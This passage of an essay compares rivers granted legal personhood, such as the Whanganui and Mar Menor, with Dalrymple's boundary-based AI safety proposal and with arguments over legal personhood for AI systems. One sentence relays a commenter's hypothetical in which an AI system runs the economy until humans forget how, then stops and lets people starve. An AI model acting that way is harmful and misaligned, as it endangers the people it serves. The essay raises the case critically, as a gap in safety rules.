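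A river's boundary is less obvious than a person's, which is most naturally the skin. An engineer could choose the wet channel, the flood plain or the whole area that drains into the river. Gurman and Kieser note a suggestion that lawmakers favour rivers because their distinct and fairly permanent shape makes them easier to delimit than other natural features. Rivers may be easier to delimit than forests, but the laws still draw the line in different places. The Mar Menor's legal person includes the land that drains into the lagoon, while the Whanganui's includes only the river and the waters connected to it. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a reader points out that some boundaries, such as those of property and towns, depend on custom and preference, and proposes that AI systems could adopt the ones the law already protects. A system could then take the Whanganui's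 extent from the 2017 Act, but it could do this only where judges or parliaments had already settled the boundary, and most rivers have no such law.

A river also seems to fail the condition about decisions. It cuts new channels, but nothing in it appears to choose a course in order to remain a river. Whanganui Iwi, who regard the river as an ancestor and a living whole, might reject that description. An engineer building the system would still have to pick one of the two views.

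Harm to a river often crosses no boundary. Los Angeles harmed Mono Lake by taking water from its streams before they reached it. A commenter on the 2023 compilation raises a similar case for people, in which an AI system could run the whole economy until humans had forgotten how, then stop and let everyone starve without invading anybody. A rule that only forbids crossing boundaries would not cover this kind of loss, but Critch's mathematics can describe it, since he also asks whether a system's surroundings stay hospitable enough for it to survive.

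A wider boundary creates the opposite problem, since some harms then happen entirely inside it. According to a summary in the compilation, Dalrymple's plan probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary that the system has to respect. The same problem arises at the Mar Menor, where Spain's law makes the farms part of the legal person, so nitrates running off a field into the lagoon never cross that person's boundary.

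A machine that protects boundaries must also account for consent. Dalrymple gives the example of a surgeon who cuts out a tumour. A machine that protected only boundaries would stop the operation, so it needs some way to recognise that the patient agreed. Digging contaminated mud out of the Atrato needs agreement too, and the river cannot give it. Someone would have to tell the machine whose permission counts, and the guardians are the obvious candidates. The proposal was meant to avoid disputes about values, but applying it to a river still requires deciding who may speak for the river.

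In the exchange about his aims, Dalrymple accepts that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that things like "clean water" and "clean air" would probably need their own specifications. Writing one of these is perhaps the most direct way a person could speak for a river to an AI system, but the result would depend heavily on who wrote it. A public health official might define clean water by the levels of nitrate and mercury that people can safely drink. A system could meet that standard while draining a lake, or while holding back the autumn rise in water level that prompts Australian grayling to spawn. A biologist would add the fish, and the people who live beside the river might add a place where they gather or pray. Dalrymple expects humans to help build the system's picture of the world, but the exchange does not cover which humans should describe the water.

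### The Whanganui as a model for AI persons

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto say they think a river's legal status could be a precedent for giving AI systems legal status. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society puts together to solve a practical problem, without first having to establish whether the entity is conscious. A society could grant some of these without others, for example by letting an AI system make contracts and face penalties but not vote.

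Courts can seize and sell a ship to pay for the harm it caused when its owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This is one of two precedents that Leibo and colleagues take from existing law. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, a court could likewise seize its money or shut down its software.

Leibo and colleagues' other precedent is the Whanganui, which concerns what people owe to an entity. In the account of Māori thought they draw on, the river is an ancestor that has shaped the lives of the people beside it, and they owe it care in return. Leibo and colleagues then imagine a community in which a single AI system has, for generations, preserved the language and history, taught the children and advised the leaders. The great-grandchildren might come to see the system as an ancestor and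 feel bound to look after it. The law could recognise that bond, as New Zealand law did for the Whanganui, without taking a position on whether the system feels anything.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, doubt that the river is a precedent of this kind. They distinguish *fictional* persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from *non-fictional* persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights the law recognises because of what they are. They class river persons as fictional. Strictly speaking, they argue, the Whanganui is still an object, and the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning it. The two cannot be identical, because the river would still exist if Parliament voted to abolish the legal person.

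They also read the ship cases differently. A claim against a ship lets a court reach absent or unknown owners, but it does not make the ship responsible for anything.

Giving an AI system a river's status would therefore not be a first step towards giving it a human's. Alexander and colleagues see no sense in "upgrading" a fictional person. A company's kind of personhood would give an AI system rights that depended on what suited the public and that a legislature could withdraw, so it would be the wrong kind for a system that deserved rights because of its nature. Alexander and colleagues would keep treating the systems of 2025 as objects. They tentatively favour the human kind of personhood for a few future systems that closely resemble people, because they think the law would otherwise contradict itself, for example when people tried to marry their companion robots or leave them money.

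Leibo and colleagues' account of rivers matches how the Whanganui Act works in practice better than it matches the Act's text. Every legal act of the river is an act of Te Pou Tupua, and without people to fill that office the river could not sign a lease. But the Act names the river itself as the legal person and sets up the office separately. The argument from abolition shows only that a river is different from its legal status, which few people would deny. It leaves open whether the river or an organisation holds that status. Leibo and colleagues would probably reply that it makes no practical difference which of them holds it, because they reject the search for what a person really is.

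Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, cites New Zealand's recognition of a river as a legal person as evidence that a state could do the same for an AI system. He thinks no state has to, and that for now none should. He mainly worries that companies would use such persons to escape blame. If a driverless car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Uttarakhand's officials raised a similar problem when they asked who would pay if flood victims sued the Ganges. Utah has already ruled out legal personhood for both AI and rivers.

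Chesterman's objection is strong where a manufacturer exists and can pay. It is weaker against the self-funding system that Leibo and colleagues describe, which has its own money and no living owner. Nobody needed the Whanganui's legal status to find a defendant, so neither case has much to do with the river.

The digital elder is a closer comparison, but the Whanganui has guardians because it cannot speak, whereas an AI elder could say what it wanted. A court might be tempted to take its word, even though the company that trained it could change what it said with an update, perhaps to make it ask for more computing power from the same company. A judge would therefore have as much reason to appoint an independent guardian for the elder as for the river, and would have to keep the company from choosing that guardian.
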